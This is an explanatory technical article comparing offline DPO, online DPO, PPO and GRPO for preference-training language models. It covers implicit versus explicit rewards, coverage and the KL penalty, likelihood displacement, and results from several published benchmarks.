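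Accuracy can fall below chance when answers are longer. After words that express agreement, training makes "completely" more likely, which makes "wholeheartedly" less likely. After words that express disagreement, it does the opposite. A paraphrased agreement that uses "wholeheartedly" can therefore lose reward while a paraphrased disagreement that uses it gains reward, unless words they share with the training answers offset the effect.

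Razin and colleagues then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data, updating every parameter. They used UltraFeedback for general chat and a separate dataset for math. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
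| Chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | New math pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Math from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models handled new wording better, and they led by more than ten points on ordinary chat pairs. Razin and colleagues suggest that new chat pairs resemble paraphrases, because they express familiar kinds of content in different words. On math and code, however, implicit rewards trained on chat were almost ten points more accurate, and the paper leaves open why. Both rewards were barely above guessing in the last row, so that comparison is little evidence of which is better.

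The explicit model kept its advantage even when it used the representations of intermediate tokens, and also when the implicit reward was computed without the reference model, so neither difference explains the gap. The explicit models also separated good answers from bad ones by wider margins, which earlier work had shown to make reinforcement learning easier.

### Where the two explanations conflict

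Swamy and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's lower ranking accuracy to the difficulty of learning a policy, but Razin and colleagues disagree and attribute it to sensitivity to wording. The Hamiltonian-cycle result disproves the simplest version of the first view, that a policy must learn to write good answers before its implicit reward can rank them above worse ones.

This result is weaker evidence against the claim that implicit rewards need more labels. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, not that a modest number of comparisons is enough to find it. Hamiltonian cycles may also be an unusually easy case for an implicit reward. If the reference model almost never completes a cycle, a partial route has almost no chance of becoming one until the last few points. $q^*$ is then nearly flat for most of the route, so the policy has little to learn beyond checking the finished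 route. In a summary, by contrast, many earlier words affect how good the result is likely to be.

The two accounts differ more clearly on very short answers. If the difficulty comes from planning, the explicit model's advantage should vanish for one-token answers. But the theorem about unseen tokens applies to exactly that case, and under it the explicit model can still perform much better. The two-word summaries seem to support Swamy and colleagues, though that experiment doesn't settle the question because it measured the quality of the final policies, not ranking accuracy on unfamiliar words.

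Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why two-stage RLHF often produces better policies than DPO, and they add sensitivity to wording as another possible cause. Both causes could operate at once. An explicit reward model might correctly rate a good paraphrase that DPO rates too low, and reinforcement learning might then find answers that the reward model rates highly.

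### When only a few features matter

Shi and colleagues give a mathematical example in which an explicit reward model needs fewer labels, even though both networks can represent everything they need to. An answer consists of two tokens, and each token has $d$ numerical features. Only $k$ of these features affect how much people like the first token, and one known feature determines the contribution of the second. With $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps is of order

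$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the explicit reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

The reward is *sparse*, meaning that most of its weights are zero, so the explicit reward model has to find the few features that matter and estimate their weights. The policy that maximizes this reward is not sparse, because DPO's probability for the first token must also reflect how good the second token is likely to be, which depends on the reference model and can involve all $d$ features.

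With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons as a separate reward model, ignoring constants. Real rewards may be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that effective reward models can rely on 4.2 to 7.5 percent of their features. For 1,000 features, that reduces the reward model's advantage to between two- and fourfold.

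The result also depends on a special way of fitting the reward model, which searches for the best set of $k$ features. The paper guarantees only an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for a computationally efficient method. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ requires roughly $d^2$ comparisons or more, and with that many, the efficient method's guarantee is no better than DPO's error. The theorem thus establishes an advantage only for an idealized reward model, which differs from the kind developers train. Razin and colleagues similarly object that the example relies on nonstandard reward models and a fitting method tailored to the true reward. Shi and colleagues themselves find no difference between the methods in a simpler linear model, where the features describe the whole answer at once.

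They trained GPT-2-large as an ordinary, explicit reward model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled either for general quality or for safety. It outperformed the implicit reward model as the number of comparisons fell. This supports the claim that explicit models use scarce labels better, but sensitivity to wording, rather than sparsity, could explain the result.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward model

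Online DPO adds fresh answers to offline DPO, and usually an explicit reward model to label them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) separates these two changes by studying *iterative DPO*, which is online DPO in a few large rounds. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and DPO trained it on pairs made from the highest-reward and lowest-reward answers.

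The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on about 4,700 prompts from HH-RLHF. A larger reward model, rather than people, labeled the original pairs and judged the final answers. The win rates in the table are averages over comparisons with the reference model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset. DP3O, the method in the last two rows, uses the explicit reward model differently, as described below.

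| Method | What the policy learns from | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Original labels | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO | New answers, labelled by an implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO | New answers, labelled by an explicit reward model | 72.7% |
| DP3O | Original pairs, with probabilities from an explicit reward model | 68.0% |
| Iterative DP3O | New answers, with probabilities from an explicit reward model | 74.3% |

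Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 9.4 points when an explicit reward model labeled the fresh answers, but by only 3.5 points when an implicit reward labeled them. The explicit reward model therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the advantage in this experiment, and fresh answers explain only part of it. The share may well differ for other models and datasets.

If the reward model is so useful, a developer might be able to benefit from it without generating new answers. DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization) does this by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's predictions. It first fits an explicit reward model to the comparisons. For each original pair, it then replaces the label with a target probability:

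$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde p\,\log p_\theta + (1-\tilde p)\log(1-p_\theta)\big], \qquad \tilde p = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $\hat p$ is the explicit model's probability that people prefer $y_w$, and $p_\theta$ is the same probability under the policy's implicit reward. The number $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label, and at $\alpha=1$ the loss is ordinary DPO.

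Suppose 70 percent of people would prefer one answer to another, but the dataset records a single choice. DPO treats that choice as certain. An accurate reward model would give a probability near 0.7, because it has learned from many similar pairs. When $\alpha$ is 0, DP3O stops widening the gap between the two answers once the policy also predicts 70 percent. The probability adds no information to the labels, but it makes the evidence from other pairs easier for the policy to use.

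DP3O recovered about half of iterative DPO's advantage. Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods' performance as comparable, which overstates the result, since DP3O scored 4.7 points lower. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO and 0.92 for offline DPO. Replacing the explicit reward model with an implicit one made DP3O worse, so the benefit did not come only from using probabilities in place of hard labels.

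The gains were smaller for larger models trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares chat answers, using DP3O instead of DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1 to 17.6 percent for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.3 percent for Llama-3-8B.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how easily each reward memorizes noise. They assigned the training labels by coin toss and trained both rewards from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. After three passes through the data, the implicit reward had memorized the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model still predicted them no better than chance. The researchers point to the output layer as a reason for the difference, since it has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit model and 103 million in the implicit one. The test used only three passes and one learning rate, so it shows how readily each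 reward memorizes labels but not how much it could memorize with longer training.

An explicit reward model still depends on the quality of its labels, and relying on it can magnify its mistakes. When the researchers reversed 30 percent of the labels, iterative DPO had a win rate of 54.4 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for offline DPO and 59.6 percent for DP3O. When they reversed 45 percent, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11.3 percent, compared with 37.6 percent for offline DPO and 39.9 percent for DP3O. Three rounds of training on the faulty reward model's choices had made the policy much worse than the reference model it started from.

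## What is lost by training on a fixed set of answers

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, fresh answers added 3.5 points to DPO's win rate even without an explicit reward model to label them.

Standard DPO has one stage instead of RLHF's two, and it trains on a fixed set of answers instead of new ones generated during training. A developer can change either of these without changing the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists offline and online learning as two versions of DPO.

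| | Fixed answers | Fresh answers from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| **No reward model fitted to the comparisons** | Standard DPO | Online DPO, labelled by people or an AI judge |
| **Reward model fitted to the comparisons** | DP3O | PPO, or online DPO labelled by the reward model |

Comparing standard DPO with PPO changes both at once, so the result can't show which one matters.

### An answer that nobody compared

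*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gives an example of what a fixed dataset can leave undecided. The reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C. The dataset has a single comparison, in which A is preferred to B. The reference probabilities of A and B are equal, so they cancel, and the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \Big(\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

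The loss reaches its minimum of zero when B's probability is zero, whatever the probability of C. A policy that always gives A reaches this minimum, and so does one that gives A with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.9.

Two-stage RLHF can't produce the second policy. Its best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. The paper proves that the policies RLHF can reach from a set of comparisons are only some of those that minimize the DPO loss.

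Rafailov and colleagues' theorem requires the reference model to give every answer a nonzero probability, which it doesn't do in the example. Real language models meet that condition, but the probabilities are often tiny. Suppose the reference model gives C once in a trillion attempts. With beta at 0.1, RLHF would make C as likely as A only if the reward model scored C about 2.7 higher. The DPO loss imposes no such requirement, because C still doesn't appear in it.

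This shows an outcome DPO can reach, but not how often it does. If the policy could adjust each answer's score separately, training on A and B would leave C's score unchanged, and C would stay rare. But in a real network, an update on one pair also shifts the scores of other answers. The paper tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers, only some of which appeared in the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from favoring them.

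### Why the KL penalty needs fresh answers

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) objects that the three-answer example relies on unrealistic assumptions. The example requires everyone to prefer A to B, which means an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model, and it allows DPO's reward for C to be wrong by any amount. The paper therefore proves a similar result with bounded rewards and a policy whose implied rewards are nearly right for the answers the reference model gives.

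Suppose those implied rewards are 0.01 too low for both A and B. With beta at 0.1, each probability is then about 10 percent smaller than it should be. A and B together account for 90.5 percent of the policy's answers, so the other 9.5 percent must be C. Since the reference model never gives C, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, and so the penalty in RLHF's objective would be too.

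The general argument is about *coverage*, meaning how fully the compared answers span the answers that the trained policy might give. Song and colleagues assume that the compared answers came from the reference model, and they measure coverage by how much likelier a policy can make any answer:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

Their guarantee for DPO requires a limit $C_{\text{all}}$ that holds for every possible policy. For RLHF, they need only a limit $C_{\text{near}}$ for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

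$$C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF}$$

$C_{\text{all}}$ has to cover policies including one that always gives the reference model's rarest answer. It is therefore at least as large as the number of possible answers, about $10^{188}$ for forty-token answers, which makes any guarantee containing that factor useless in practice.

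$C_{\text{near}}$ is enough for RLHF because its policy's KL divergence from the reference model is limited. The policy could match the reference model and incur no penalty, so the best policy must gain at least as much reward over the reference model as it loses to the KL penalty. If the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$, and the KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. Without a limit on the scores, RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues consider the limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, while nothing similar limits an implicit reward. They acknowledge that $C_{\text{near}}$ can be large, since a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make a few answers vastly more likely.

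During training, RLHF samples fresh answers from the policy and uses them to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. If the policy starts to give C nine times out of ten, most of those samples will be C, and each will add a large penalty. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the answers in its dataset, so if C is not among them, drifting toward it adds no penalty.

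This suggests a cheap repair. HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), which Song and colleagues propose, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh answers. Nobody has to label those answers, and there is no reward model. The researchers tested it on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
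|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and still wrote better summaries, though its win rate was below PPO's. For Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4 percent with DPO and 30.7 percent with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

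### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can also go wrong on the answers its fixed dataset does contain, because it often makes both answers in a pair less likely. The loss still falls as long as the gap between them widens. If the preferred answer becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one improve a hundredfold. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability goes to other answers, which is harmless if they are about as good as the preferred one but can be catastrophic if they mean the opposite.

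DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when it trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on one pair of answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were variants such as a lowercase "yes".

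The cause lies in how a language model scores tokens. It multiplies its hidden representation of the text so far by a list of weights $W_z$ for each possible next token $z$. To favor the token $y_w$ over $y_l$, training moves the hidden representation in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. That changes the log-probability of every token:

$$\Delta\log\pi(z\mid x) = \eta\; W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big) + c$$

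Here $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ is the same for all tokens. If the two tokens have similar weights, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token.

Suppose each token has a single weight for how negative it is, with 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the representation in the direction $2 - 3 = -1$, away from negativity in general. If the model starts with probabilities of 80 percent for "No", 15 percent for "Never" and 5 percent for "Yes", a step of size 1 changes them to about 22, 2 and 76 percent. The odds of "No" against "Never" have improved 2.7-fold, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Real training also adjusts the weights themselves, which pushes "No" back up, so displacement occurs only when the change in the representation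 outweighs the change in the weights.

For longer answers, the hidden representations matter as well. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden representations at each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a score for how strongly a pair should cause displacement:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed from group to group. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

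### A model that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. After training, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

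These models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training them to prefer one refusal to another made both less likely, as it did with "No" and "Never", and some of the probability went to harmful answers. The drop in refusals is striking because the training had no other aim, such as helpfulness, that might have discouraged refusing.

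The models wrote these answers themselves, so the problem isn't limited to pairs borrowed from other models. But the pairs were fixed once training began. If the researchers had kept sampling during training, the judge could have rejected harmful answers once the policy started to produce them. That should limit the damage, but the researchers did not test this.

When the researchers filtered the data to keep only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but when they kept more, the rates fell again. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. The success of filtering fits the Olmo 3 team's finding that DPO needs enough contrast within each pair.

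*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a third answer to each pair, which the reference model writes by choosing the most likely token at every step. The loss penalizes the policy for giving that answer, but only while the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the preferred one. In the best version, the penalty grows in proportion to that error. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 41.8 percent with DPO to 46.4 percent for Llama 3 8B, and from 66.9 to 78.2 percent for Gemma 2 9B.

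Sun doesn't measure likelihood displacement, and it isn't clear that the method helps with it. The method lowers the probability of one more answer without controlling which answers gain that probability. For a model that already refuses unsafe requests, the greedy answer is often a refusal, so the penalty could make the problem worse. Sun leaves safety tests and the question of when to penalize a greedy answer to future work.

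If neither answer in a pair is very good, a policy should give both less often, so a falling probability is not always a fault. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the dataset lacks the best answer and DPO finds it anyway. DPO does this by lowering the probability of both answers in the data and generalizing from the features they share with the best one. In their account, DPO depends on this kind of generalization, and without it the probability can just as well go to a bad answer.

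### Online and offline training with the same loss

Two studies from 2024 tried to measure what fresh answers contribute. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used IPO for both online and offline training, so the loss was the same and only the source of the answers differed. The policies had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of people, labelled four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline policies trained directly on those labels. For the online policies, a smaller preference model trained on the same labels, then labelled fresh answers.

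The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that moves further has had more opportunity to improve. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the clearest lead on summaries and helpfulness. It used one fixed group of settings, while the offline results were the best from a range of learning rates, penalties and training lengths.

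Tang and colleagues next asked whether online training does better than offline training only because it covers more answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy had the same training answers and labels as the online run, but did little better than one trained on the original data, except on Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did no harm. Which answers appear in the data therefore can't explain the whole gap. Their order matters too, apparently because a pair is most useful when its answers resemble what the policy currently tends to write.

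This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because their argument concerns a penalty measured on the current policy's answers. A shuffled dataset can't provide that penalty, however many answers it includes.

Better answers did not close the gap between online and offline training either. Offline training on pairs written by a finished online policy barely improved the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model, which made the pairs close to on-policy at the start of training. Consistent with this, Swamy and colleagues later found that one round of online DPO brought no advantage when the fixed pairs came from the policy they were about to train. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

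The study also found that policies that are better at ranking answers can be worse at writing them. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies did no better than guessing but wrote better answers. The probability of the preferred answers fell in both kinds of training, but more sharply in offline training.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh answers matter, using tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length. They varied how many answers the policy wrote before each round of updates. When the shortest answers were best, the policy had to move to answers that the reference model rarely wrote, and PPO learned faster and did better with fresher answers. When answers of average length were best, freshness made almost no difference,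 because the reference model already wrote plenty of good answers.

The researchers also tested online DPO, which trains on fresh answers ranked by a reward model. In the tasks where the best answers were rare, it learned faster than offline DPO and found better policies than either offline DPO or PPO. So fresh answers and the DPO loss can each help. However, the length tasks are much simpler than real preferences, and the researchers caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO.

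The two studies may also help explain when displacement occurs. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of both answers for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, it raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one. They suspect that the paired answers in UltraFeedback differ more in meaning, because the answers come from models of different ability. That would fit the CHES results, but the two tests also used different models, so model size could also be responsible.

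### How online DPO works

Each training step of online DPO works as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
3. A labeler chooses a preferred and a rejected answer from each group.
4. The DPO loss on these new pairs updates the policy.
5. The updated policy answers the next batch.

In iterative DPO, the answers are somewhat out of date by the end of each large round. Tang and colleagues' results with light shuffling suggest that a small delay does little harm.

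The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example, in which the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 12 answers to each of 242,688 prompts, about 2.9 million in all. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. The run took less than 12 hours on 24 computing nodes, eight of which were used only for scoring.

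The Apertus team also compared several kinds of training from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The two benchmarks test how well a model follows instructions that a program can check:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
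| The same reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO improved Multi-IF scores about twice as much as offline DPO, and only online DPO improved IFEval scores. This evidence is more recent than the 2024 studies and comes from a more capable model, but the comparison is less controlled. The fixed pairs used for offline DPO came from 24 other models and were labeled by a different judge, so the gap may partly reflect the labels and the quality of the answers.

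Online DPO alone led the 70-billion-parameter model to give short, brittle answers. The team therefore ran offline DPO first and then online DPO, which improved the model in all areas. A policy that samples only from itself can't learn from answers it never writes, and this one already tended to give short replies after reinforcement learning. Pairs written by other models may have supplied the longer answers it lacked.

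### Who labels the fresh answers

Standard DPO needs only the original comparison labels, but online DPO needs new ones throughout training. These can come from people, an AI judge or a reward model.

People would be the most direct source of feedback, and their choices would add new information about what people want, including about answers the policy has only just started to give. But a run the size of Apertus's would need at least 242,688 new human choices, each from a group of 12 answers, and training would have to wait for them. With human labelers, it is more practical to update the policy in a few large rounds than continuously.

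An AI judge can score new answers as the policy changes, which makes online DPO possible without fitting a reward model to comparisons. The judge is still a separate network that scores answers during training, and in the Apertus run, judging took a third of the hardware.

The policy could label its own answers with its implicit reward. Zhang and colleagues' gain of 3.5 points shows that this can work. But Tang and colleagues found that their policies ranked their own new answers no better than chance, so the implicit reward is an unreliable substitute.

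The remaining option is to fit an explicit reward model to the original comparisons, as Swamy and colleagues did in their experiment. This needs no further human work, but the reward model tends to become less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers it was fitted to, which Tang and colleagues observed in their own preference models. The main drawback is that this option brings back the separate reward model that DPO was designed to remove, so training has two stages, with the DPO loss in place of PPO.

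## How the two methods compare in tests, cost and current use

DPO did better than PPO in the first published comparison, in 2023. In two larger comparisons in 2024, PPO did better, by a little on chat and by a lot on code. Since then, researchers have mostly compared offline DPO with online methods, and developers often use both DPO and reinforcement learning on the same model.

### The original DPO experiments

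Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large was given the openings of movie reviews and had to write positive continuations. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores, so the researchers knew the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores, so an inaccurate reward model can't explain why PPO did worse on this task.

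The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent, with each method at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36 percent and PPO's 26 percent. GPT-4 was a reasonable judge here, since it agreed with people on 67 percent of the summaries in the direct comparison, about as often as people agreed with each other (65 percent).

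The third task was dialogue, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The researchers tried a public PPO model but could not get it to beat the base Pythia. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 answers per prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did as well as this substitute or better, but that is only weak evidence of how DPO compares with PPO.

The result on summaries has not held up well. In Song and colleagues' later experiment on Reddit posts, PPO beat both DPO and HyPO.

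### Safety and code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* examines why DPO led academic benchmarks while products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. In tests on Anthropic's dialogue data, with Llama 2 7B as the starting model, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42 percent of the time and DPO's 30 percent, with the rest ties. PPO's lead was smaller against iterative DPO, at 36 percent to 28.

The safety test used about 30,000 expert comparisons and the same 7-billion-parameter model. Two published scoring models rated the answers, one for harm and one for helpfulness. The helpfulness scores are relative to an existing safety-trained model.

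| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

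DPO's result depended heavily on fine-tuning and filtering. The right combination raised its safety rate by 40 points, but the last filter removed most of its helpfulness. PPO, starting from the original model, reached nearly the same safety rate as the best DPO run and stayed helpful.

The gaps were widest in competitive programming. The researchers trained CodeLlama 34B on each of two collections of programming problems with test cases, APPS and CodeContests. The table shows the share of problems solved. The model had five attempts per problem on APPS. On CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

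| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% | 1.1% | – |
| PPO, tuned | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass through the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model wrote meaningless snippets. Basic PPO also made the model much worse on APPS. Three changes fixed this: rescaling the training signal within each batch, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. These changes mattered little on dialogue, where even basic PPO scored well above DPO. PPO's results also depended on model size, and a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly fewer APPS problems after tuned PPO than before.

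The code results are better evidence about optimization than about learning from preferences. No person compared any programs, and PPO used the exact test results as its reward instead of a reward model's estimates, which can be wrong. On this evidence, a developer who can run tests has good reason to prefer PPO to DPO, but the result doesn't carry over directly to chat, where the reward model has to be learned.

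### Identical data on a 13-billion-parameter model

Ivison and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods, using the same labelled pairs and cutting the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each. PPO's reward model was the same size as the policy and was trained only on those pairs. The scores are averages over categories drawn from 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
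|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of dataset affected scores far more, so a developer with limited time would gain more from better comparison pairs than from switching algorithms.

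The two methods differed more on some skills than they did on average. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. Some of these gaps come from one or two datasets. Nearly all of PPO's safety advantage comes from Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO scored 79.4. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer. More than half of the coding gap arose because DPO made the model worse at coding than it had been before preference training, mainly on Nectar and StackExchange. In truthfulness, PPO was 8 points behind on Nectar but ahead on UltraFeedback.

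The 0.7-point advantage also calls for some caution. Ivison and colleagues report a score of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in their main comparison, but 61.7 for the same setup in a later test of training speed. They found the overall advantage statistically significant, but a single pair of runs could easily be misleading.

In this experiment, PPO could train on unlabelled prompts, whereas DPO would have needed pairs of answers to those prompts and a label for each pair. With prompts from a grade-school math dataset and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised accuracy on that kind of problem from 46 to 62 percent. But when the researchers repeated the work with Llama 3 8B, adding math and coding prompts lowered the score of PPO with a large reward model from 65.8 to 58.9, below both DPO's 64.1 and the starting model's 61.3.

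As with any comparison of PPO and offline DPO, these tests can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of fresh answers.

### Comparisons with GRPO and online DPO

More recent projects often replace PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO trains an extra network, the *value model*, to estimate how well an unfinished answer is likely to score. It needs this estimate to tell whether an answer did better than expected. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that GRPO avoids the value model by comparing answers to the same prompt with each other. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and in the simplest form each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

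$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so GRPO makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Online DPO using the best and worst answers from the same group would also make the first more likely and the last less likely.

It is therefore not very surprising that the two perform alike. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared them on tasks with and without checkable answers. Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO. A semi-online version of DPO, which updates the answer-writing copy of the model less often, came close to both. Similarly, in the Apertus results in the previous section, online DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scored within two points of each other on both instruction-following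 tests.

If DPO does as well as GRPO once it trains on fresh answers, the DPO loss was probably not the main reason that offline DPO trailed in the 2024 results. The exception is programming, where iterative DPO did badly even with nearly perfect labels. Nobody has shown whether a fully online version would have avoided that.

Some researchers still favor offline DPO for tasks where it is expensive to have the model make new attempts during training. Zhou and colleagues trained OffSeeker, a web research agent with 8 billion parameters, only on fixed data. It scored 26.6 on a Chinese-language browsing test, slightly above the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, an agent four times its size trained with online reinforcement learning. But most of OffSeeker's ability came from supervised fine-tuning, which had brought its score to 24.2 before DPO.

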